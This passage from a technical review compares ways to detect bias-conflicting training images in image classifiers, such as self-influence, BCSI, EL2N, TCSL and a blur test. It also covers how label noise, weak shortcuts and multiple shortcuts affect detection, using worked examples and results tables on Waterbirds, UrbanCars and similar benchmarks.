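These numbers are almost certainly accuracies after repair, although the paper's caption labels them detection precision. The rows for SelecMix alone and for basic influence exactly match the paper's accuracy tables, and SelecMix alone has no pivotal set, so it has no detection precision. The values for basic influence also differ from the precision of the pivotal sets reported earlier.

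On Waterbirds, basic influence, TracIn and MoSo all improve worst-group accuracy by 15 to 16 points, and the differences between them are within the noise. TracIn doesn't use a Hessian, so the inverse Hessian seems to add little to the repaired model's accuracy on this dataset once the detector is biased. The methods could still differ moderately in precision without affecting accuracy after repair noticeably.

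Arnoldi is the exception, with a Waterbirds result almost 19 points below basic influence and no better than SelecMix alone, although Jung and colleagues describe its performance as comparable. It may have discarded the directions that distinguish conflicting images, as in the earlier illustration. A reporting error is also possible, because the same standard error, 3.12, appears for Arnoldi on both datasets and for basic influence on Biased FFHQ.

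The results on Biased FFHQ give little reason to choose one estimator over another. TracIn has the highest average, but its 3.4-point lead over basic influence is only about one standard error of the difference.

### Why scores don't add up for similar examples

The usual way to estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples is to add up the influence of its members. This estimate can be badly wrong when the members resemble each other.

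Suppose a model has a parameter w that only five identical training examples use. Each example has a target of 1, the model predicts w, and the loss is half the squared error. A penalty of w²/2 pulls w towards zero, so training ends at w = 5/6. Removing one example moves w to 4/5, and the loss on that example hardly rises because the other four keep w close to 1. Removing all five moves w to 0. The table shows how much the loss on one of the examples rises when all five are removed.

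| Method | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Actual retraining | 0.486 |
| Sum of influence scores | 0.023 |
| Sum of rescaled influence scores | 0.028 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 0.033 |

The sum is too small by a factor of 21. Rescaling helps only slightly because it accounts for the curvature each example contributes individually, but not for the curvature lost when the whole group is removed. For this reason, the theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* assumes that different examples have nearly unrelated gradients, which is unlikely for a group of bias-conflicting images that share a background.

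The last row uses a method from Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They keep the usual estimate of how far the parameters move but add a second-order term for the effect of that move on the loss. This term is a sum over pairs of examples. For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the contribution of examples a and b is proportional to

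(p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) × similarity of their features

where p is the predicted probability of label 1, and the Hessians determine how to measure similarity. Similar examples with the same label have a positive term, which means that they are partly redundant. Similar examples with different labels have a negative term, because together they help to locate the boundary between the classes.

A biased detector makes large errors on two waterbirds in forests and represents them similarly, so their interaction is strong. In the shortcut-only illustration, the product of the errors is 55 times larger for a pair of conflicting examples with the same label than for a matching aligned pair. Adding up scores is therefore especially unreliable for the images that BCSI is supposed to find.

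In all six combinations of dataset and model that Heo and colleagues tested, their method ranked the effects of removing groups of similar examples better than ordinary influence did, with a rank correlation up to 0.67 higher. The method doesn't correct the estimated movement of the parameters, so it still falls far short in the case of five identical examples. When the researchers added an older correction for that movement, the results stayed about the same or got worse.

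### What this means for a set of conflicting images

Similar conflicting images can be hard to detect because they lower one another's self-influence. In the example above, each of the five has a self-influence of 0.005. One alone would have a self-influence of 0.125, or 27 times higher. Most of that difference arises because the model fits the five examples better than it would fit one. A biased detector avoids much of this effect by not learning from the conflicting images, but each image still has lower leverage, and so a lower score, when there are many like it. BCSI could therefore rank a single albatross in a forest above a large group of similar pelicans in forests, even though the pelicans matter more as a group.

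For repair, the error goes in the opposite direction. Adding or upweighting several similar images helps less than their individual scores suggest, because the images repeat some of the same evidence. Heo and colleagues used ordinary influence to choose training images from a pool of 5,000 digits. The smaller selections came mostly from a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than those trained on random selections. With the interaction term, the selections were as varied as random ones and produced better networks. Jung and colleagues avoid favoring a few classes by taking 100 images from each, but their procedure doesn't prevent the images within a class from being near-duplicates.

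A flagged set also contains mistakes, whose effects can cancel those of the correct choices. About a third of the Waterbirds pivotal set is aligned. On a test image of a waterbird over land, the conflicting waterbirds should lower the loss while aligned landbirds raise it, so a total near zero could hide two large effects. Choi and colleagues address this by clustering the gradients of a group and estimating a separate weight for each cluster. With two clusters, the share of variation that their estimates explained (R²) rose from 0.89 to 0.95 for a logistic regression on dogs and fish, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary sum already ranked the groups well in both cases. They tested random groups from ordinary datasets, so we don't yet know whether the clusters would separate conflicting from aligned images in a pivotal set.

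## Loss, forgetting and fragility as alternative signals

For a logistic last layer, self-influence is the model's squared error on an example multiplied by the example's leverage. Computing the error alone takes one pass through the network and no Hessian, so influence is worth the extra computation only if leverage improves the ranking. Several scores that need less computation leave out leverage, and some don't use the error either.

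### What the cheaper scores measure

The simplest score is the **loss**, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. **EL2N** is the distance between the model's class probabilities and the correct label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With two classes, EL2N equals √2·(1 − p), so it ranks examples in the same order as the loss. Self-influence here is half the square of EL2N, multiplied by leverage.

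With ten classes, EL2N also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. An image with p = 0.1 scores 1.27 if the model puts the other 0.9 on a single wrong class, but 0.95 if it spreads the 0.9 evenly over all nine wrong classes. A biased model usually puts most of its probability for a conflicting image on the class associated with the shortcut. EL2N may therefore separate conflicting images from merely confusing ones slightly better than the loss does.

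**Prediction entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It doesn't depend on the label, so it is low whenever the model is confident, even when the model is wrong. The table shows the three scores for the earlier illustration with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples.

| Score | Shortcut only: aligned | Shortcut only: conflicting | Task signal learned: aligned | Task signal learned: conflicting |
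|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| EL2N | 0.17 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Entropy can't separate bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples in a model that has learned only the shortcut, because the model is just as confident about the examples it gets wrong. It can separate them once the model has learned the task signal, because the model is then less confident about the conflicting examples. Entropy would therefore be a poor choice for the biased detector that BCSI uses.

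The **forgetting count** is the number of times during training that the network classifies an example correctly and later gets it wrong. Read literally, this definition gives a count of zero both to examples the network never learns and to those it learns at once and never forgets. The score therefore seems unsuited to a strongly biased detector, which may never learn many of the conflicting examples.

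**Embedding distances** don't require training on the dataset. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the score measures how far these are from typical ones. SelfSup clusters all the images and uses the distance to the nearest cluster centre, while SupProto uses the distance to the centre of the image's own class.

### Loss and influence on ordinary models

Before introducing BCSI, Jung and colleagues used four datasets to compare self-influence with the loss, the gradient norm and influence on the training set. The results appear in the same bar chart as the earlier ranges for SI, which has no printed values. Its axes cover a narrow range, so the four scores can't differ by much if every bar is visible.

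The best and worst scores differ by at most 6 of the 240 conflicting images on Waterbirds, and by at most about 5 of the 96 on Biased FFHQ. The plot axes for Colored MNIST and CIFAR10C allow larger gaps, up to 15 and 10 percentage points. So on at least two of the four datasets, self-influence has no meaningful advantage over the loss with an ordinary model. All four scores do badly there, which suggests the model is more of a problem than the choice of score.

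Influence on the training set has a weakness of its own. It adds up an example's influence on every training example, which gives

influence on training set = ∇T(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

where T is the total training loss. At a minimum of T, its gradient is zero, so every example scores zero. A ranking by this score depends entirely on training having stopped short of the minimum. On CIFAR10C, its precision fell as training went on, as did that of self-influence.

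### Results on other datasets

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested EL2N, entropy, forgetting counts and both embedding distances on ten datasets. They started from pretrained networks and trained them normally, without trying to make them more biased. For images, they trained for 20 epochs to compute EL2N and entropy, and for 200 epochs to count forgetting.

EL2N and entropy were well above chance on all five datasets in the main comparison, while results for the other scores were mixed. The datasets were Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors), UrbanCars (city and country cars, with a nearby object as the shortcut) and CivilComments (toxic and neutral online comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut). The table gives average precision in per cent, with dashes for values that appear only in a chart.

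| Dataset | Random order | Forgetting count | Distance to class centre | Distance to class centre, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7 | 23.9 | – | – |
| UrbanCars | 5.0 | 13.8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift | 30.4 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| CivilComments | 38.2 | – | 37.3 | 45.8 |

Forgetting counts are useful on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but on MetaShift they are hardly better than the distance to the class centre. Dharmasiri and colleagues describe the embedding distances as near random on the last three datasets in the table. This is clearly true of UrbanCars, but on CivilComments the fine-tuned version beats chance by 7.6 points, more than the 5.5 points that forgetting gains on MetaShift. Their appendix also lists three datasets on which embedding distances carry about as much signal as the scores from trained networks: MultiNLI (pairs of sentences), CelebA (hair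 colour) and a version of UrbanCars with two shortcuts.

Fazla and Hashemi looked for pairs of Waterbirds images with similar features, using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The pairs mostly shared a background, even when the birds looked very different, which helps explain why the distances are unreliable. With such features, a waterbird in a forest is close to thousands of landbirds in forests, so it is probably near a cluster centre and gets an unremarkable SelfSup score. It should still be far from the centre of the waterbird class. On UrbanCars, the shortcut is only an object beside the car, and it may affect the features too little for either distance to detect it.

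The average precision of EL2N is also reported only in a chart, but another experiment indicates its strength. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected the 10% of UrbanCars images with the highest EL2N, balancing the two classes, and measured the selection's bias level. This is the highest ratio of a shortcut value's share within a class to its share overall. If the shortcut is equally strong in both classes, the ratio is twice the share of aligned images. The selection's ratio was 1.54, so about 23% of its images were conflicting, compared with 5% in the full dataset. It therefore contained about 184 of the 400 conflicting images. The 10% with the lowest EL2N had a ratio of 2.0, so almost none of them were conflicting.

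### Scoring the shortcut and the task separately

In Waterbirds, a high loss can mean that the background contradicts the label or that the bird is hard to recognize. Fazla and Hashemi argue that any score that rises with the loss combines these two difficulties, and that the shortcut dominates the score early in training (a consequence of their Theorem 1). When they removed the backgrounds from the dataset, the EL2N scores of two images changed considerably. The shortcut's dominance is a defect for their purpose, which is to select a small but varied training set, but it is useful for finding conflicting examples, where the difficulty of the bird is the unwanted part of the score.

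Their two-stage cumulative sample loss (TCSL) uses two networks to separate the difficulties:

1. Train a biased network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after each epoch give more weight to examples with a low loss. An example's average loss over these epochs is its shortcut difficulty, TCSL_s.
2. Freeze the biased network and train a second network for the full number of epochs. Before computing the training loss, add the logarithms of the biased network's probabilities to the second network's outputs.
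3. Compute each example's loss from the second network's outputs alone. The average over all epochs is its task difficulty, TCSL_c.

The illustration with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples shows why the second network learns the bird. Suppose the biased network assigns 95% probability to the class that the background suggests. Before the second network has learned anything, the combined prediction gives the correct label 95% for an aligned example and 5% for a conflicting one. The total pull is then the same for both groups, 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 for the aligned examples and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 for the conflicting ones. The two groups pull in opposite directions on the background, so those pulls cancel, while their pulls on the bird are in the same direction and add up.

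Averaging the loss over training takes little compute and can substitute for the memorization score, which is the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. This score is leave-one-out retraining with accuracy in place of loss, so TCSL and self-influence approximate nearly the same quantity. TCSL does this by recording losses during training, while self-influence uses gradients and curvature at a single point.

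Waterbirds allows a direct test of the two scores because its birds and backgrounds come from different photographs. Fazla and Hashemi trained ordinary networks on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone, and used the average losses as reference scores. They computed the cosine similarity between these references and TCSL_s, using either their own biased network or one trained with GCE.

| Biased network | Similarity to background score | Similarity to bird score |
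|---|---|---|
| Fazla and Hashemi's reweighting | 0.823 | 0.568 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| GCE, q = 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.641 |

Their reweighting isolates the background somewhat better than GCE, the loss BCSI relies on. For the 100 images with the highest task difficulty, TCSL_c had a similarity of 0.918 to the bird score.

These similarities overstate the agreement, because losses are never negative and so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine similarity. For two independent scores with exponential distributions, it would be about 0.5, not far below the 0.568 in the table. Restricting the comparison to the 100 highest scores probably raises this baseline, because those scores differ less in relative terms. A rank correlation would have been more informative. The comparison with GCE is more convincing, since the baseline should be similar for each network.

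Fazla and Hashemi also plotted the distributions of the scores. Conflicting images had higher EL2N and TCSL_s than aligned ones, while TCSL_c was similar for both groups. Of the two TCSL scores, TCSL_s is therefore the one that detects conflicting images, and it is essentially the average loss of a biased network. TCSL_c adds information about whether the bird itself is hard to recognize. Fazla and Hashemi divide the biased network's loss curves into two clusters to choose which images count as conflicting, so they don't have to guess how many images conflict. However, their evidence for the scores measures similarity, so it doesn't give a detection precision to compare with BCSI's.

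The full score takes about 1.1 times as much compute as ordinary training, but TCSL_s alone needs only the first tenth of training. With the TCSL paper's settings for Waterbirds, that is 30 epochs, compared with 15 for the three detectors used to build a pivotal set.

### The training procedure matters more than the score

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) kept the score almost unchanged and varied the training. It ranked images by the epoch in which the network's probability for the correct label first passed a threshold. In UrbanCars with two shortcuts, images that match both should come first and images that match neither last. The paper compared each ranking with this order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order.

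| Training | Kendall's tau on UrbanCars |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 |
| Removing each image once the network has learned it | 0.79 |
| The same, plus extra weight for images that the network already fits | 0.85 |

On CelebA, with smiling as the label and age and gender as shortcuts, tau rose from 0.14 with ordinary training to 0.69 with the full procedure. The extra weight is a power of p, like the factor p^q in the gradient of GCE. However, most of the gain on UrbanCars came from removing learned images, which BCSI does not do. Removal stops images that fit the easiest shortcut from influencing what the network learns next.

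These results show that the order in which a network learns its examples can be almost useless after ordinary training and very informative after a different kind of training. That doesn't mean the same procedure would improve BCSI, since tau measures the order of the whole dataset and precision measures only the top of the list.

### A signal that survives convergence

All the biased detectors above rely on stopping training before the network fits the conflicting examples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, objects that someone then has to decide when to stop, and that people often do so using validation data with shortcut labels. He argues that a fully trained network still treats the two groups differently, even though the loss no longer distinguishes them. In his account, the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule and memorizes conflicting images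 individually, which makes its predictions for the conflicting images more fragile.

Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred every training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes.

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 7.3% |
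| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 56 | 69.6% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 were conflicting. Recall was 70.4% and precision was 36.6%, a lift of about 7. Precision was higher for waterbirds, where about half of the flagged images were conflicting, than for landbirds, where about a third were. The method needs no cut-off and only two passes through an existing network. But Kumar tried it on only one dataset, with one random seed and one blur strength.

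*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) also describes networks that learn a simple explanation for the majority of examples and memorize the exceptions. Memorization can bring the training loss to zero, which leaves no training signal for learning a better explanation. The paper uses held-out predictions, which come from a model that was not trained on the example, to detect memorization. This comes close to measuring directly what self-influence estimates, because a memorized example has almost no loss in training and a high loss when held out.

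Memorization probably isn't the main reason the blur test works, however. Kumar's network correctly classified 77.8% of the landbirds on water and 57.3% of the waterbirds on land in the test set, which it could not have memorized. If the training images are about as hard, the network would have misclassified only about 65 of the 240 conflicting ones without training on them, but blurring changed the prediction for 169 of the 240.

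A simpler explanation is that the network uses both the bird and the background, and the blur damages the bird more. Water still looks blue when blurred, but a beak or wing pattern may disappear. The network then relies on the background, which changes its prediction mainly when the background points to the wrong class. The test would therefore depend on the type of shortcut. In CIFAR10C, where the shortcut is a corruption such as pixelation, blurring could remove the shortcut and leave the object recognizable. Applying the blur to test images that the network classifies correctly would help decide between the explanations. If bias-conflicting test images changed class as often as bias-conflicting training images, memorization could not be the reason.

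The same estimate is relevant to the view that detection has to happen early. An exact measurement of memorization in Kumar's network would find roughly 65 conflicting images that the network misclassifies when they are held out of training, along with about 78 aligned ones. It would miss nearly three quarters of the conflicting images, because the network has learned enough about birds to classify them correctly without training on them. This supports Jung and colleagues' explanation for the low precision of plain self-influence, but only for those images. The other conflicting images seem to be memorized, and a last-layer influence score can miss them because it holds fixed the features that the network learned partly from them.

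The blur result is also consistent with the early-training evidence. Errors on conflicting images disappear during training, but the network still relies on the background, and a suitable perturbation can expose that reliance. Kumar's preliminary experiments suggest that his signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints. The method replaces the choice of epoch with a choice of perturbation, which may require some idea of what the shortcut is.

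### Why the figures can't rank the methods

Waterbirds is the only dataset on which all these methods have some result, but the results measure different things.

| Method | Network | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SI (Jung and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | precision, 240 flagged | 17% to 19.5% |
| BCSI pivotal set (Jung and colleagues) | three ResNet-18s, 5 epochs each | precision, at most 200 flagged | 64.3% |
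| Forgetting count (Dharmasiri and colleagues) | pretrained ResNet-50, 200 epochs | average precision | 23.9% |
| TCSL_s (Fazla and Hashemi) | pretrained ResNet-50, 30 epochs | similarity to background score | 0.823 |
| Blur test (Kumar) | pretrained ResNet-50, converged | precision, 462 flagged | 36.6% |

The pivotal set has much higher precision than the blur test, but it contains at most 200 images, so its recall can't exceed about 54%. With 462 images flagged, even a perfect method would reach only 52% precision. The blur test doesn't rank the images it flags, so choosing 240 of them at random would leave its precision at 36.6% on average. Plain SI has about half that precision when it flags the same number of images, but the networks differ in size and pretraining, and either difference could explain the gap.

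Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. Conflicting examples make up 30.4% of MetaShift in Dharmasiri and colleagues' version, while Fazla and Hashemi list 300 conflicting examples and 1,500 aligned ones.

None of these studies tests BCSI against loss, EL2N, entropy, forgetting counts, TCSL or the blur test under equal conditions. Jung and colleagues compare BCSI directly only with plain SI, and the scores in their bar chart that need less computation don't come from the biased detector. The comparison would be easy to run, because the detector's outputs contain everything needed to compute the loss and EL2N. It would show how much leverage contributes once the detector is biased. In the illustration, leverage keeps a hard aligned example below the conflicting ones even when the shortcut-only model gets it completely wrong, whereas EL2N does not. But TracIn, which uses no curvature,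 led to slightly higher accuracy than basic influence after repair on Waterbirds, so the practical benefit of leverage may be small.

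## Wrong labels, hard examples and weak shortcuts

Researchers used self-influence to find wrong labels years before anyone used it to find conflicting examples, and a detector built on it will flag both if the training set contains both. Jung and colleagues added no wrong labels to their data, so their precision figures apply to nearly clean datasets. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that Waterbirds contains some mislabelled birds. Other datasets may have many more wrong labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes label noise as pervasive even in ImageNet.

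### What wrong labels do to precision

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 500 are conflicting and 1,000 have random wrong labels, and both kinds score equally high while everything else scores lower. Flagging the 500 highest-scoring images then catches about 167 conflicting and 333 mislabelled ones, a precision of 33%. Without the wrong labels, precision would be 100%. Flagging all 1,500 finds every conflicting image, but precision stays at 33%.

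Although the lift is also 33, which would normally suggest a good detector, these false positives do more damage than ordinary ones. A wrongly flagged aligned image is at least a valid example of its class, but two thirds of the images flagged here are mislabeled and would teach the model something false. Precision would fall to about 9% if the noise rate were 10% instead of the 2% in this example.

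Intersecting several runs may not improve precision, because the same labels are wrong in every run. Suppose each of ten classes has 50 conflicting and 100 mislabelled images, and each of three runs independently selects 100 of these 150 at random. An image has a 30% chance of being in all three selections. The intersection contains about 444 images, 148 of them conflicting, so precision is still 33%. A single run would have found 333 conflicting images at the same precision.

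### Whether leverage can separate them

A detector that relies on the background makes the same prediction for a landbird over water and for a waterbird over water mislabelled "landbird". Both images have the label "landbird", so their loss and EL2N scores are equally high.

The mislabelled waterbird and the landbird over water could differ only in leverage, since the first has ordinary features and the second has unusual ones. The table shows the effect of mislabelling one of the 95 aligned examples in the earlier illustration.

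| Self-influence | Shortcut only | Task signal learned |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Aligned, wrong label | 0.078 | 0.57 |
| Conflicting, correct label | 1.48 | 0.027 |

In the model that has learned the task signal, a mislabeled example scores 21 times higher than a conflicting example because both features contradict its label. In the shortcut-only model, the conflicting example scores 19 times higher than the mislabeled one, entirely because of leverage. This effect of leverage is a better reason to keep the inverse Hessian than the results on clean data, where TracIn did about as well without it.

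The advantage disappears if the detector's features no longer represent the bird. The two images then have the same features as well as the same loss, so the equal ranking in the 50,000-image example becomes realistic. Testing this would require adding wrong labels to a benchmark and computing BCSI on it.

With two classes, a wrong label can also hide a conflicting example. If an annotator labels a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, the label matches the background, so the detector gives the image a low score.

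### Experiments with both problems

In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) trained models on data with both a shortcut and wrong labels. They compared the scores that several debiasing methods give to each kind of example. For every method that used the given labels, the scores of mislabelled aligned examples overlapped with those of correctly labelled conflicting ones.

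Ahn and Yun tried cleaning the labels first, on a training set with almost 5,000 wrong labels. Nearly all the cleaning methods removed almost every wrong label, but they also removed bias-conflicting examples. The methods kept those examples only when Ahn and Yun gave them 50 times the normal weight, which requires knowing which examples are bias-conflicting.

Their own method, DENEB, uses prediction entropy, which doesn't depend on the label:

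1. Train a biased network, and after a warm-up period train it only on examples with low loss, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled.
2. Compute the entropy of the network's predictions for every example, and sample examples in proportion to it.
3. Train the final network on these samples with a loss that resists wrong labels, such as GCE.

Entropy failed in the earlier illustration because the shortcut-only model gave the task signal no weight. We have no reason to expect this of a network trained on aligned examples, since both features predict the label. With a weight of 3 on the shortcut and 1 on the task signal, entropy would be 0.09 for aligned examples and 0.37 for conflicting ones, whatever their labels.

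The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets, in per cent, for a minority fraction of 1% and a noise rate of 10%.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | 25.4 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2 | 23.8 |
| GCE alone | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| DENEB | 91.8 | 26.1 |

DENEB is far ahead on Colored MNIST, but its lead on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is within the noise. Entropy seems to solve the problem when the shortcut is a colour, but there is much less evidence that it works for harder shortcuts. On photographs of actions, where the shortcut is the place where the action happens, DENEB scored about 8 points higher than ordinary training.

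Jo and colleagues ran a similar test on Waterbirds, flipping a random share of the training labels. They compared their own method, POTER, with Group DRO, AFR and KNN-RAD. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. KNN-RAD, from *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), corrects labels using similar examples before retraining the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

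| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

At a noise rate of 10%, about 456 aligned images have a wrong label and only about 216 conflicting images have the right one. If a detector ranked both kinds equally, its precision would be 32%, so AFR's 30-point loss is not surprising.

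POTER weights training images by their features rather than their loss. It compares each training image with bias-conflicting validation images of the same labelled class, and gives more weight to training images with similar features. A landbird labelled "waterbird" resembles none of the real waterbirds in the validation set, so it gets little weight. POTER needs validation images with correct class labels and shortcut labels, which a user of BCSI doesn't have.

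Jo and colleagues also concentrated the noise in the conflicting groups. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3% with 60% wrong labels. At that rate, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labeled "landbird", which matches their background, so a biased detector would miss them.

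### Influence functions for systematic labelling errors

*Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) uses influence scores to look for wrong labels. Labelling bias means that annotators make more errors on some groups than on others. To imitate it, the researchers took the 11,791 training images of 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small convolutional network on these images. They then computed each training image's average influence on the test images the network misclassified, using only the diagonal of the Hessian.

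At one threshold, this score flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and 0.40% of the others. That is about 1,070 correct detections and 42 false ones, or a precision of roughly 96%, compared with 10% for random picking.

The results were much weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the positive cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as negative, and computed influence from the last layer of a ResNet-18. Relabelled scans scored higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlapped far more than on MNIST. For one misclassified scan, 3 of the 10 most harmful training scans had a flipped label. They compare this with a chance rate of 20%, but they flipped only positive cases, so the rate in the whole training set is lower. Even if it were 10%, a random pick of 10 scans would include three or more flipped labels about 7%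 of the time, so this example is weak evidence. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, which suggests that the score also flags unusual images with correct labels.

These experiments measure influence on misclassified test images, so they don't show how well self-influence would work. The difference could matter for telling wrong labels from bias-conflicting examples, because influence on another image can be positive or negative. When a model misclassifies a test image of a waterbird on land, a correctly labelled training image of another waterbird on land should reduce the loss on that test image, while a similar training image labelled "landbird" should increase it. Self-influence would be high for both training images. But the signed score requires correctly labelled test images, and the result depends on which errors the model makes on them.

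### Aligned examples that look unusual

Correctly labeled examples can also be false positives. Biased FFHQ has only 96 conflicting portraits, so even a perfect ranking would put four aligned ones in the top 100. Jung and colleagues show several aligned portraits from the top 100 of their BCSI ranking. They report that, as with the conflicting portraits, people who fit the correlation between age and gender less well have higher scores.

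An aligned face with a correct label could still score high if the shortcut or the task signal is hard to recognize. A detector that relies on gender could give a high score to a young woman whose hair or clothing is more common among the men in the data. If the detector has also learned something about age, an old man who looks young for his label could score high too.

These mistakes are probably less harmful than flagging a typical aligned image, because an image with a weak shortcut does less to train the model to rely on that shortcut. POTER, for example, gives a waterbird on a mixed background of land and water more weight than one on open water, although both count as aligned. Precision counts flagging either image as an equal mistake, so it may understate the value of a flagged set with many borderline cases.

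### Weak shortcuts

The four main benchmarks have strong shortcuts, apart from the versions of CIFAR10C with large minority fractions. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) studied shortcuts that are rare enough to be hard to detect but still cause errors. They trained a classifier to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The classifier misclassified many women with glasses as men.

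The training images include no counterexamples to the rule that glasses mean "man". The usual definitions also give odd results. If "no glasses" counts as pointing to "woman", the 90% of men without glasses are conflicting, which makes the minority fraction 45% when there are equal numbers of men and women. Fazla and Hashemi's condition would require glasses to be more than ten times as strong a feature as everything else that distinguishes the two classes, so early training should not separate the groups by loss. Mulchandani and Kim found that it didn't, even when half the men wore glasses.

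To find out which training images cause a network to learn a rare shortcut, they drew a line through the centre of 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). They then drew the same line on test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

- When the 100 images were the easiest of their class, almost none of the test images were misclassified at the end of training. The network relied on the line in the first few epochs and later stopped doing so.
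- When the 100 images were the hardest, the network misclassified almost all of the test images, and its reliance on the line did not fall as training went on.

They measured difficulty with an early EL2N score on the original images, before adding the line. The pull 1 − p from the discussion of GCE can explain the result. Once a network classifies an easy image confidently from the object, that image does almost nothing more to push the network toward using the line. A hard image keeps a high loss, which the network can easily reduce by using the line.

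Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses likewise greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest, up to 97% of the group, had no benefit. Mulchandani and Kim also reduced the errors without knowing who wore glasses, by pruning the hardest images of each class before training.

When the shortcut is strong, the hardest images are mostly conflicting, and a repair should give them more weight. When the shortcut is weak, the hardest images include the aligned images from which the model learns it, and giving them more weight could make the model worse. Both kinds can have high self-influence, so a user looking for conflicting examples can't tell from the ranking alone which situation applies. Mulchandani and Kim make the same distinction for pruning. When the shortcut is strong, they do not prune the hardest images overall, because this would mainly remove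 images without the shortcut.

An example can also score high for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which studied pruning on ordinary datasets, describes the highest-scoring examples as often noisy or difficult.

Removing the responsible images after training may do little to reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by planting patterns in a few training examples. On all three datasets, neither training for 70 more epochs without those examples nor using influence functions to approximate their removal made the networks rely much less on the pattern.

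### Several shortcuts at once

An image can contradict one shortcut and follow another. In one version of UrbanCars, for example, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. Suppose each shortcut is right for 95% of 8,000 training images, independently of the other. The table shows the four resulting groups and the loss for each under a hypothetical detector with weights of 2 on the background, 1 on the object and 0 on the car.

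| Background | Object | Images | Probability of correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows | follows | 7,220 | 95% | 0.05 |
| follows | contradicts | 380 | 73% | 0.31 |
| contradicts | follows | 380 | 27% | 1.31 |
| contradicts | contradicts | 20 | 5% | 3.05 |

The detector correctly classifies the 380 images in which only the object points to the wrong label, and an aligned image with an ambiguous background could easily have a higher loss than these. The 400 images with the highest loss are those in which the background points to the wrong label. In 95% of them, the object still points to the correct label, the same share as in the full training set. A model repaired with these images could stop relying on the background and rely on the object instead. Precision measured against the background alone would be 100% and would not reveal this.

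Only 20 images contradict both shortcuts. A user could run detection again after the first repair, since the remaining shortcut would then have more effect on the loss. *Sebra* applies a similar idea by removing learned images during training.

With many classes, it can be unclear what counts as a shortcut. *Spuriosity Rankings* found that 63.8% of the shortcut features it identified were part of the task for another class. An image that contains objects from both classes may contradict the shortcut, have a questionable label, or both. The paper also found mislabelled training images by inspecting classes in which the shortcut seemed to lower accuracy. In Hard ImageNet, which Mulchandani and Kim also used, skis and dog sleds share snow, trees, hills and people as shortcuts. Their networks mistook dog sleds for skis but never skis for dog sleds, so a shared shortcut can harm one class and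 not the other.

Some repair methods don't need to identify the conflicting images. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le et al., 2025) extracts a part of a trained network that groups images by class rather than by shortcut, and reports that this reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once.

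## Influence on a reference set: finding the examples that teach the shortcut

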